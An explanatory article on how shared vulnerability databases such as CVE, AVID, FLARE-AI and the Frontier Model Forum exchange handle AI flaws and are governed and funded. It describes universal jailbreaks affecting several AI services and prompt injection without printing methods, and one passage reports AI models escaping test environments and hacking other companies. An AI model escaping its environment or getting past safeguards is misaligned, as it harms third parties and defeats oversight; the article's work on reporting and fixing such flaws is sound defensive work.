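# Governance and independence of shared vulnerability databases for AI systems

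## What a shared vulnerability database does and who runs one

A shared vulnerability database records weaknesses in software or AI systems, and several organisations contribute to it and rely on it. The best known is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which has assigned standard identifiers, such as CVE-2024-50050, to publicly known software weaknesses since 1999. Similar collections now exist for AI. Some are open registries that anyone may read, and others are private channels in which AI companies tell each other about ways round their models' safeguards.

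### Why defenders need one name

In 1998, a dozen leading security organisations each used a different name for the same vulnerability in phf, a small phone-book program for web servers. It let an outsider run commands on the machine. Cisco called it "HTTP–cgi-phf", IBM called it "ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1", and the Bugtraq mailing list called it "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". Martin, Christey and Baker list all twelve names in *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, under the title "Vulnerability Tower of Babel". An administrator with a scanner from one company and an alert from another had no quick way to tell whether both referred to the same vulnerability.

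*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999), the paper that proposed CVE, describes an attempt to connect the security tools at MITRE, a non-profit company that gives technical support to the US government. For weaknesses in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, one scanner's documentation listed 13 checks, one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4. Nobody could say how many weaknesses there were. Without a common list, someone has to maintain a mapping between every pair of databases. That takes n(n − 1)/2 mappings for n databases, or 66 for the twelve organisations that had named phf. With a common list, each database needs only a mapping to that list, so twelve are enough.

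AI systems make the problem worse because the same flaw turns up in so many of them. In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, a security software company, noticed that Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building on language models, unpacked data from the network with a Python function that can execute any code the data contain. They found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang, and in Modular's Max Server. Programmers had copied it from one project to the next; the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Four of these products each received a CVE identifier. When Oligo published its findings, SGLang had an incomplete fix, Microsoft's research framework Sarathi-Serve had no fix, and neither had an identifier. A company that ran SGLang and watched only for CVE identifiers would have missed the problem.

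Reporting is even harder for someone who finds a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that recipients do not pass reports on by default. Someone who finds a flaw in many companies' models must therefore report it to each company, and the forms for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alone range from 7 to 20 fields.

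### Flaw, vulnerability, jailbreak, incident

An AI flaw is any reproducible condition in an AI system that breaks its security, safeguards or intended behaviour, whether or not an attacker is involved. For example, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) lists gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased as AVID-2022-V001. The OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database* entry explains that two reports support this record, each measuring the bias in a different setting with its own metrics and data.

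A vulnerability is, more narrowly, a weakness that someone can exploit to break a system's security or its safeguards, such as the hole in Llama Stack. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) confine the term to exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and add that such a weakness allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Longpre and colleagues define a flaw in almost the same words, except that the policy may concern safety, security or other undesirable effects. The bias in bert-base-uncased is therefore a flaw under their definition, but it has no obvious place on the CVE list because it gives no one unauthorized access.

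A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block, and it is universal if it works across many kinds of harmful request. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles vulnerability reports, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. One jailbreak worked on eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the other on seven, with almost the same wording each time. Both could be used to obtain material on drugs, weapons, phishing and malware, which makes them universal. Not every vendor accepts that a jailbreak is a vulnerability. In a reply included in the record, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it saw a traditional jailbreak and no "architectural-level vulnerability". The record therefore lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one of the jailbreaks,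 although it also includes DeepSeek in a list of affected services.

An incident is an event that causes or nearly causes harm, and a flaw is a weakness that makes such an event possible. For example, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the companies' test environments and hacked other companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the victims of OpenAI's models included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The break-in at Hugging Face was an incident, and the weaknesses that allowed it, both in the test environment and at Hugging Face, were flaws. A single flaw can cause hundreds of incidents or remain in a product for years without causing any.

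### Four functions that people confuse

Naming a flaw means giving it an identifier and a short description, so that two people can be sure they mean the same thing. Mann and Christey wanted CVE to link databases together "and nothing more". They did not want to wait for agreement on how to classify vulnerabilities, and cited chemistry as a precedent. Lavoisier and his colleagues listed the 33 known elements in 1787, 82 years before Mendeleev's table of 1869.

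Enrichment adds the information a defender needs to act on a named vulnerability: a severity score, the type of weakness, and the affected versions. The US standards institute, NIST, enriches CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database using only public material. It used to enrich all of them, but according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026), it announced in April that it would enrich only the highest-risk records because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. New vulnerabilities still receive identifiers, but NIST will not enrich many of their records.

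Coordinating a fix means telling the affected vendors about the flaw, giving them time to fix it and deciding when to publish. For the two jailbreaks, the CERT Coordination Center notified five companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. A clearinghouse is a body that receives reports, passes them to every affected party and manages fixes and publication. The CVE Program is not a clearinghouse. It requires no particular disclosure policy of its participants, so readers cannot tell from a CVE number whether the vendor had any warning.

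In a confidential exchange, members of a closed group share knowledge with each other and do not aim to create a public record. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has run such an exchange under an agreement made in March 2025. Its members share jailbreaks, among other things. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority after an event, and from incident response, which means containing the event and recovering from it.

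One organisation can perform several of these functions but does not have to. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, AVID and the AI Incident Database allow public disclosure but do not coordinate with other organisations. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates with other organisations on the incident reports it receives but does not allow public disclosure of them. A report filed with AVID may therefore not reach the vendor.

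### Four kinds of operator

A government-sponsored database is publicly funded, but the government doesn't have to run it. CISA sponsors CVE, the leading system for naming software flaws, while MITRE holds the copyright and trademark. CISA also sponsors the records of the CERT Coordination Center, a leading coordinator of fixes.

Independent non-profits run AVID and the AI Incident Database. The member companies that share flaws through the Frontier Model Forum's exchange also fund and govern it. Other databases belong to a single company. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, classes huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, as an industry database. AI developers' own reporting channels are also company-owned, and those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take reports only about each company's own systems.

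The kind of operator affects where pressure on a database is likely to come from. A government sponsor can cut the budget, a non-profit can run out of money, and a company that owns a database can sell it or close it. The members of an exchange are also the vendors whose flaws it handles. These risks don't prove that a given database is badly run.

### Flaws in AI and flaws found by AI

People use "AI vulnerability" to mean either a flaw in an AI system or a software flaw found by AI. A flaw in an AI system lies in the model, its safeguards or the software that serves it. The Llama Stack hole, which human researchers found, is an example. A software flaw found by AI is usually in ordinary code, such as an operating system or an encryption library. If a language model finds a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, for example, the existing CVE procedures fit it well. Some flaws belong to both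 categories, such as a bug in vLLM found by an AI tool.

Software flaws found by AI caused most of the alarm in 2026 and led to most of the new institutions. Google's threat analysts counted 5,045 vulnerability disclosures in January and 10,740 in August (Greig 2026, *Google*). *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson 2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record from before Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding them. The year's CVE disclosures had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). By comparison, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) held 53 entries in June 2025, according to Bieringer and colleagues.

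Rising totals alone would not show that AI is the cause, and NIST's figures show that submissions were climbing steeply before 2026. Software maintainers give better evidence. The OpenSSL team told Poireault (*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, 2026) that its security inbox had gone from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May that the kernel's private security list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same bugs.

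A flood of this kind affects everyone who runs software, including banks and power companies, which is probably why institutions have formed around it so quickly. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project (2026) described a panel on a US executive order that proposed a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The speakers widely agreed that overwhelmed organisations needed something like it. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to build a clearinghouse for open-source software and critical infrastructure. Poireault counted at least five industry projects and coalitions with similar aims, all announced between May and July.

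These bodies exist to get code patched, but a jailbreak often has no line of code to patch. Readers should therefore check which kind of flaw a newly announced "AI vulnerability clearinghouse" will accept. One of the five coalitions is involved with both kinds. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA introduced in July, works on defending software in general, but in August its participants also proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for incidents and near misses in AI systems. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents SAFE as a draft for public comment, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still described it as a request for comments in September.

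### Four questions to put to any database

- *Neutrality.* Can a party with a stake in a record decide alone whether the database admits it, how severe it is, or whether it stays?
- *Access.* Who may read the records, and on what terms?
- *Disclosure rules.* When does the operator reveal a flaw, to whom and in what order, and who can delay it?
- *Permanence.* If the funder, owner or vendor changed tomorrow, would the record remain available, citable and traceably unaltered?

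Mann and Christey's 1999 proposal for CVE dealt with early forms of the questions about neutrality, access and permanence. They wanted a list that was public, stable and independent of any one perspective. They passed over ISS's X-Force database, one of the most complete of its day, because copyright prevented others from distributing it freely. They meant independence in a technical sense, since a network scanner and an intrusion alarm represent the same weakness differently and the list should favour neither. Independence from commercial interests is a harder matter, because many of the organisations now authorised to publish CVE records are vendors describing flaws in their own products.

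A confidential exchange closes its records to the public so that its members will speak freely. An assessment of the exchange has to weigh the lack of public access against that benefit.

| Database | Function | Operator | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | Naming publicly known software vulnerabilities | MITRE, with other authorised organisations | US government, through CISA |
| AVID | Naming and describing AI flaws, including those that need no attacker | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit | Grants and donations |
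| AI Incident Database | Public record of AI incidents, largely from press reports | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Grants and donations |
| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Confidential exchange of flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Frontier Model Forum | Member companies |
| SAFE (proposed) | Confidential collection and analysis of AI incidents and near misses | Working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a Linux Foundation project | None yet; still a draft |

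## How a flaw in an AI system becomes a public record

A flaw enters the CVE list when an authorised organisation decides that it is a vulnerability, that it is or will be public, and that it falls within the organisation's remit. The rules for these decisions work well for bugs in the software that runs a model, but much less well for jailbreaks. Two other projects, AVID and FLARE-AI, try to cover some of what CVE leaves out.

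### Who may assign an identifier

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign CVE identifiers and write the records. There were 502 CNAs at the end of March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). They include product suppliers, open-source foundations, research teams, bug-bounty companies and national response teams.

Under the CVE Program's rules, each CNA works within a written scope, which the programme publishes. A supplier's scope can be as short as "Supplier X's products only". A research team's scope normally covers the flaws it finds, unless the product is already in another CNA's scope.

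Roots oversee the CNAs, approving their scopes and sorting out disagreements, and Top-Level Roots oversee the Roots. The CVE Board approves the rules, can revoke a CNA's status and settles any scope dispute that the lower levels cannot. MITRE is the programme's Secretariat, a Top-Level Root and a CNA of last resort.

A CNA of last resort handles flaws that no other CNA can or will take. Its scope is broad and it may receive many requests, so the rules don't require it to publish an advisory or to notify a supplier that is not itself a CNA. A small project could therefore learn of its own flaw from the CVE list.

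### From report to record

Suppose a researcher finds a memory bug in an open-source library that companies use to serve language models. A malformed request makes the library write outside the memory it has set aside, which crashes the server and might let an attacker run code. Versions 2.1 to 2.4 have the bug. The company that maintains the library is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA).

The researcher has to go to that company first, because its scope fits best. The programme calls this the right of first refusal. Since version 4.2.0 of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026, every CNA has had to offer a way to request an identifier without terms that restrict assignment or publication. A company that doesn't can lose its right of first refusal, and the researcher may then go elsewhere. Without this rule, a supplier could refuse to assign an identifier unless the researcher agreed to keep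 the flaw secret.

The company agrees that the bug is a vulnerability and reserves an identifier, in this example CVE-1900-0001, because the programme keeps the year 1900 for examples. The researcher and the company can now use the number in their drafts while the company writes a patch, though no public record exists yet. If nobody ever discloses the bug, the company must reject the number. The company also may not wait for the patch before assigning an identifier, since CNAs should assign identifiers to vulnerabilities "whether or not a Fix is available".

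The company should publish the CVE record within 24 hours of publishing its advisory, and must do so within 72. The record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the weakness, describe it in English and link to at least one public page about it. That page must already exist or be published at the same time, because a CVE record cannot be the first and only disclosure. A severity score is not required. If the company misses the 72-hour deadline, its Root may tell a CNA of last resort to publish the record instead, and ownership of the record can pass to the new publisher.

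The company should then update the record when something material changes, such as the release of version 2.5 with a fix. But a CNA may weigh the effort of an update against the record's age and the value of the new information. In urgent cases, a Top-Level Root can ask the Secretariat to make a critical correction that the CNA has not made.

If a bug is already public and the company refuses to assign it an identifier, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root. If the Root decides the bug is a vulnerability, it must get another CNA to assign an identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. The whole process should take about six days if the Root hears promptly. If the bug is still secret and the company decides it isn't a vulnerability, the researcher is left with the programme's dispute procedure, for which the CNA rules set no 72-hour limit. A researcher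 who keeps a bug secret to protect users may therefore wait longer for an identifier than one who posts it online.

### Disputed and rejected records

Anyone may dispute a published record on the grounds that no vulnerability exists, the identifier should not have been assigned or the description is wrong. A record marked "disputed" stays on the list with a tag and an explanation, and programme members who display it must show both.

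A CNA may reject a published record because it has decided there was no vulnerability, because two records describe the same one, or because it used the wrong number. It must explain why. The CNA is often the product's vendor, so it has a stake in the outcome.

### What the rules make of AI

The CNA rules mention AI and machine learning only as examples, alongside cloud services, in a rule that a CNA may not grant or refuse an identifier merely because of the kind of technology involved. This principle dates from the 2024 rewrite of the rules, which three CVE Board members discussed in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the programme's podcast, We Speak CVE. Under it, a supplier may not refuse an identifier for a flaw merely because the product is a model, though not every flaw in a model counts as a vulnerability.

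The CVE Program has had trouble deciding which AI flaws should get identifiers. Minutes from the CVE Program (2024) show that in December 2024 one Board member wanted guardrails for AI quickly, before outside organisations shaped the scope. A month later, the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey on assigning identifiers to AI-related flaws had produced "surprisingly mixed results". Its AI Working Group was still trying to agree on what "model", "system" and "parameter" meant.

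The same group later drafted a playbook for organisations that release products with AI in them. It covered prompt injection, in which text that a model reads overrides its instructions, and bugs in the loading of model files. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record the group's view that most problems arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. That may well be true of the flaws people report to CVE, but it is less reassuring for jailbreaks, where the weakness lies in the model or the safeguards around it.

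### Two cases

For comparison with the library bug above, suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak of a model that its developer offers only as an online service. The developer sometimes changes the model without telling anyone, and the public sees a product name but no version number.

| Condition in the CNA rules | Memory bug in the library | Universal jailbreak of the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
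| Harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, or breaks a security policy | Meets it: the server crashes | Doubtful: the attacker gains forbidden answers, not access |
| Is more than a bypass of an inherently imperfect defence | Meets it | Probably fails, with two possible exceptions |
| Affects a publicly available product | Meets it | Meets it |
| Affects a product the record can identify | Meets it, by version | Meets it, by name and dates |
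| Counts as a single flaw | Meets it: one patch fixes it | Unclear, but a CNA in doubt should assign one identifier |
| Has a public page to cite | Meets it once the advisory is out | Can meet it without revealing the method |

A record can identify a product without a version number by giving its supplier, name and dates, so "the model as served between 3 and 10 March" would be enough. The rules also provide a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. After the record is published, a company that runs the library can compare its own version with the record to see whether it is affected, but a customer of the hosted model cannot tell whether today's model still has the flaw and must rely on what the developer says.

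The main obstacle is rule 4.1.6, which says a CNA should not count it as a vulnerability when someone gets past an "inherently imperfect" technique for detecting or blocking attacks. The wording is probably aimed at antivirus scanners and similar tools. But a filter that tries to spot harmful requests is plainly a detection technique too, and nobody claims that such filters are perfect. It is less clear whether training a model to refuse such requests also counts as a "technique" under the rule.

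The rule has two exceptions, one for a specific vulnerability in the implementation, such as a bug in the filter's own code, and one for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". A researcher with a universal jailbreak can argue that the second exception applies, because a safeguard that fails across many kinds of harmful request does not work at all. The developer can answer that the safeguard still stops most people who try. The rules set no threshold for how often a safeguard must fail before it counts as ineffective.

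The definition of a vulnerability leaves room for argument too. A jailbreak exposes nobody's files and takes no service offline. The best argument for calling it a vulnerability is that it violates a security policy, but a developer can respond, as DeepSeek in effect did, that its content rules are not a security policy. If the developer does call the jailbreak a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree. A CNA that tries in good faith to decide and cannot should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

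The memory bug gets a record almost automatically, but whether the jailbreak gets one depends on who judges it. A supplier that doesn't want the jailbreak recorded has a defensible reason to refuse. A Root could overrule the supplier, but it can use the fast track only once the jailbreak is public.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability response at CISA, told a conference in Arizona that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE Program. As Infosecurity Magazine reported, Johannes Kaspar Clos of the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, said he would welcome them as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) and mentioned Anthropic as a candidate. Microsoft and Google had already been CNAs for years because of their older software businesses. The call was aimed at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had begun to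 find large numbers of bugs in other people's code.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let AI companies assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they discover for a six-month trial period, on stricter terms than those for an ordinary research CNA. A person must validate each finding, and the company must supply reproducible evidence. The company should also propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said it doesn't want one. If the supplier is a CNA, the company may not assign an identifier. If the supplier is not a CNA, the company must tell the supplier that it can choose its own CNA, and may publish after 72 hours if nobody else has.

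All this concerns ordinary software flaws found by AI. The pilot's working requirements are written for products that belong to someone other than the participating company. The company must identify the product by a repository or a download, and a hosted model has neither. One sentence in the pilot's text mentions focusing research on "frontier labs' products and applications", which sounds as if it means flaws in the labs' own products. No participating company is named in the text.

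The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August describe the pilot as a limited way to bring in organisations that could report at great scale, with no change to the rules for existing CNAs. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August show that the Board discussed how outsiders saw the pilot's purpose and terminology. It decided to set up a small group to review scope, duplicate findings and credit for discoveries.

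Not everyone thinks the volume of CVE records is an emergency. The vulnerability analyst Jerry Gamblin argued at a CVE event on AI in July that CVE is a naming programme and that counts are higher partly because people have got better at finding and documenting bugs, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

For flaws in AI systems, the more important change would be for a developer to become the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own models. It would then have a conflict of interest, because it would be the first to decide whether any jailbreak of those models gets a CVE ID.

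### AVID's rebuild

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts flaws that need no attacker, whether or not anyone has breached a security policy. It has two types of record. A report documents a particular finding, and a vulnerability groups one or more reports under a single entry. The identifier contains an R for a report or a V for a vulnerability. For example, AVID-2022-V001 records gender bias in a language model, and AVID-2026-R0010 records a path traversal bug in the database tool DB-GPT.

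In 2026 AVID stopped adding vulnerability entries. Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID* that the database would, for the time being, keep every new submission as a report because the community has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. CVE's working group had run into the same problem, but CVE has to decide whether to assign an identifier, while AVID can store the evidence and classify it later.

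The rebuild also narrowed AVID's scope from all machine learning to general-purpose AI: models with downloadable weights, hosted models and assistants, the libraries developers use, and finished applications and agents. Older entries remain, with a note that AVID curated them under the broader scope.

AVID once sorted every record by its own taxonomy of security, ethics and performance. That taxonomy is now one of several in a library, and organisations can add their own in a standard format. A security team can look at severity scores while a policy team sorts the same records by regulatory category.

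The release added 277 reports. Bieringer and colleagues had counted 53 entries in June 2025, so the total would be about 330 if AVID removed nothing and both figures count the same things. Majumdar promised a new release every week or two. Much of the growth comes from other sources. Some reports restate published CVEs, including a set about the AI agent OpenClaw. Others come from automated tests of language models, such as scans for jailbreaks. CVE mostly lacks reports of the second kind. Majumdar cites three individual flaws as typical of the new AVID: a path traversal, an authorisation bypass and a prompt injection that lets an attacker run code. At least the first two are ordinary software bugs in AI products, which a CNA could handle with little difficulty.

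Both of the invented flaws could go into AVID. A connector that imports records from NIST's database by CVE number could bring in the memory bug, and the jailbreak would count as a report about a hosted model. AVID now has an automated tool that turns a web page into a report ready for submission, because nearly all its early contributors disliked filling in the long form. Majumdar's announcement describes no editorial review between submission and publication, so it is unclear how carefully anyone would check either report. Until AVID explains what happens at that stage, its reports are best treated as references to evidence that readers should check themselves.

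### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

A report in AVID may never reach the developer, and FLARE-AI is meant to solve that problem. Its lead authors are Shayne Longpre of MIT, Elaine Zhu of Northeastern University, Carson Ezell of Harvard and Avijit Ghosh of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Their co-authors include staff of CERT, Google and AVID's parent organisation, so some recipients of reports helped to write the system. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025.

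Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting channels and found that only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The longest form, run by MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53 fields. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they must know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms have a field for the model's name, but leave the other details to free text or omit them. Only CERT's and Google's forms include a question about whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, although recipients called this critical for deciding what to handle first.

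FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the normal process stops and the system sends the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. The other two answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter may fill in up to 30.

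FLARE-AI produces each report as a file in JSON-LD, a format that labels each piece of data so that another organisation's software can interpret it. If the reporter marks a particular model as affected, FLARE-AI suggests the developer, the relevant coordinators and the incident databases as recipients. The reporter chooses among them and can also download the file and send it by hand. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. It is therefore not a database, and a report becomes a public record only if a recipient makes it one.

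For the invented jailbreak, the most useful route is through the CERT Coordination Center, which has already published a record of two jailbreaks affecting several companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, the centre's platform for handling vulnerability reports. Specialists there, including the university's AI security incident response team, review the reports and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers concerned. The reporter does not first have to persuade a CNA that the jailbreak meets the definition of a vulnerability.

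Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) launched the tool on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, calling it a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations. The fuller design described by Longpre and colleagues would automatically deliver reports to a choice of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Before the launch, security researchers tried prototypes on real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed points that confused them. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether the system leads to more reports or quicker fixes, so the case for it still rests on the faults of existing reporting forms.

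### Can the old practice be stretched?

FLARE-AI and the CVE working group both assume that software security's way of handling flaws can be extended to AI. Bieringer and colleagues think adapting it is "doomed to fail", partly because outsiders often cannot reproduce a flaw in an AI system. Security researchers can usually inspect vulnerable software, but a model and its training data are often trade secrets. Even the owner may be unable to trace the flaw, because it could come from polluted data, reused model weights or the training code.

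They also doubt that the usual lists of vulnerabilities would be useful. Inputs that fool one model tend to have counterparts for almost any other, so recording that a given model is open to such attacks adds little. Attacks can differ from query to query, and there can be dozens or hundreds of ways to construct them, which could overwhelm a system built to handle each case slowly and carefully. Often no complete fix exists, which undermines the practice of keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. The harm also depends on how the system is used. A vision system that confuses red with green is a serious hazard in a self-driving car but a nuisance at a supermarket checkout, where it is used to recognise apples.

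The proposed alternative is to record which weaknesses attackers actually exploit and to share harmful inputs in batches called disclosure datasets. To protect trade secrets, a model's owner could demonstrate the cause of a flaw on a separate public model. Under the proposal, an independent third party would oversee the reporting.

Others would rather build on what exists. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) base their process on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and extend it to algorithmic flaws. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) call for a new standard of reporting and coordination and for protection for outside researchers, and present a 34-author paper in support. The two camps disagree less than "doomed to fail" suggests. Cattell and colleagues agree that machine learning needs a specialised approach,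 and Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth co-authored both the Bieringer paper and the FLARE-AI paper.

Several of the objections are weaker when naming a flaw is treated separately from fixing it. A CNA needs reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, not a demonstration that any outsider can repeat, and it should assign an identifier even if no fix exists. Trade secrets and the lack of a fix therefore do not keep a jailbreak off the CVE list. Bieringer and colleagues themselves accept that CVE is suitable for bugs in machine-learning software, and cite one in TensorFlow.

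The objection about numbers is harder to answer. CVE counts flaws as separate vulnerabilities if each can be fixed independently. The memory bug can be fixed by patching a few lines of code. But one round of retraining a model might block a thousand harmful prompts and make fifty old ones work again, and it is unclear how many vulnerabilities that should count as. CVE's rule for doubtful cases is to assign a single identifier, which here would produce a record with very little information for defenders. The Board has already faced a milder version of this problem in ordinary software. On 5 August it discussed a CNA that had grouped several vulnerabilities in one record to cope with rising volume, and members worried that this would break security tools designed for one vulnerability per record.

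A disclosure dataset avoids the counting problem because a developer can run the whole batch against each new model and see which inputs still work. Unlike a CVE record, which can describe a jailbreak without revealing the method, the dataset consists of the harmful inputs themselves, so a public copy would be as useful to an attacker as to a developer.

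## Who controls and pays for the public registries

The CVE Board approves the rules for numbering authorities, so it could decide by vote whether a jailbreak should get a CVE identifier. But the Board has no money of its own. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, pays for the CVE Program, and MITRE runs it under a contract with the agency. In April 2025 that contract came within hours of lapsing. Since then, CISA, a group of Board members, two members of Congress and two European organisations have each made a different proposal for who should be in charge.

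### Sponsor, operator and Board

In a 2026 explainer for the security company runZero, Tod Beardsley described how the three bodies share power. Beardsley has sat on the Board since 2017 and used to head a vulnerability response section at CISA. CISA sponsors the programme and pays for it from year to year. MITRE in practice operates it and does the technical work. The Board gives guidance and direction and governs itself, and CISA cannot appoint its members.

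CISA holds three of the Board's 24 seats, which are divided among 21 full members and three liaisons. Beardsley thinks CISA already has outsized influence because it holds these seats and pays for everything. The Board grew without much of a plan. It has many members from US software vendors and a few researchers, open-source developers and international representatives, but nobody from a foreign government.

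The attendance list in the CVE Program's minutes for 5 August includes Microsoft, Red Hat, Broadcom, CrowdStrike and Panasonic among the members' employers, and gives no employer for seven members. Of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, only Microsoft appears, together with its subsidiary GitHub. If the Board voted on whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities, most of the companies whose models can be jailbroken would have no declared employee among the voters. Their absence would remove one conflict of interest, but it would also make it likely that few of the voters had ever handled a jailbreak.

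CISA and MITRE also have roles at several levels of the programme. Both are Top-Level Roots, so disputes about a refused identifier can reach them before reaching the Board. As the Secretariat, MITRE also organises the Board's votes and carries out many of its decisions, and it has a seat on the Board. If a researcher complained about how MITRE handled a request, MITRE would be involved in almost every stage of the appeal.

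### What the Board can and cannot decide

The Board can change the programme's rules quickly. On 5 August 2026 it agreed to open a two-week vote on version 4.2.0 of the CNA rules, and the new version took effect on 25 August. According to the CVE Program, at the same meeting it opened one-week votes on two policies that members had received about three weeks earlier. One covers identifiers that people use publicly before the CNA has published a record, and the other covers inactive CNAs.

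Two weeks later a gap turned up in the second policy, which did not explain what happens to unused identifiers when a CNA loses its status. In practice the CNA returns them and the programme rejects them for that year. According to the CVE Program's minutes for 19 August, the Board added a sentence saying so and decided that the change needed no second vote because it described existing practice.

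The Board has much less control over the daily work. It can give the Secretariat tasks, and in August it asked MITRE to mark records in which a CNA had bundled several vulnerabilities, but it seems to have little power to make MITRE act. Beardsley, after nine years on the Board, writes of being "desperate" for real authority to make MITRE update the website and demand better descriptions and machine-readable data, and to "actually see it happen in my lifetime".

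The contract is between CISA and MITRE, so the Board cannot renew it, change its value or hire a different operator. If the Board decided that universal jailbreaks should have identifiers, it could vote to rewrite rule 4.1.6, on imperfect defences. But if the programme then needed specialists to test whether a jailbreak was real, or new software to record when a hosted model had changed, CISA would have to pay for the work and MITRE would have to do it.

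### The contract scare of April 2025

In a letter that became public on 15 April 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, warned that funding for CVE was about to expire. The government appeared to have no intention of renewing the contract. MITRE told reporters that if the funding lapsed, it would add no new CVEs and the programme's website would eventually go offline, though old records would remain available on the code-sharing site GitHub.

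The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE for 11 months* reports that the contract was worth $57.8 million and was due to expire on Wednesday 16 April 2025, with an option to extend it until 16 March 2026. CISA took up the option on Tuesday evening and announced it the next morning, but did not answer questions about what would happen after the 11 months. The $57.8 million should not be read as the yearly cost of CVE, because it is the value of the whole contract and Barsoum spoke of "programs", including MITRE's list of weakness types (CWE).

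CISA has since described the episode as an administrative delay. An official quoted in Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* said that a "broad internal contracting review" briefly held up the renewal and that operations continued without disruption. Brumfield, by contrast, writes in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CVE appeared for about a day to be heading for an abrupt shutdown. Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* reports that the scare came during an "efficiency-driven purge" of several CISA contracts.

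These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The contract already included the option, which supports CISA's account, since the agency had only to decide and commit the money, with nothing to negotiate. But Barsoum said afterwards that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the programmes going. Government agencies often pay for contracts in instalments, so the phrase doesn't prove that money was short, but it suggests that the next instalment was not yet in place when MITRE sent its warning.

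Which explanation was right made little difference to users of the list. If CISA's account is correct, a paperwork review at one US agency nearly stopped the naming of new software vulnerabilities for everyone, and adequate funding would not have prevented it.

### What replaced the old contract

In early 2026, before or around the end of the 11 months, CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract. Brumfield reports that the new contract removes the looming expiry that had caused the panic. According to unnamed sources, CVE appears to have moved from a discretionary item, which an agency can cut to save money, to a protected line in CISA's budget.

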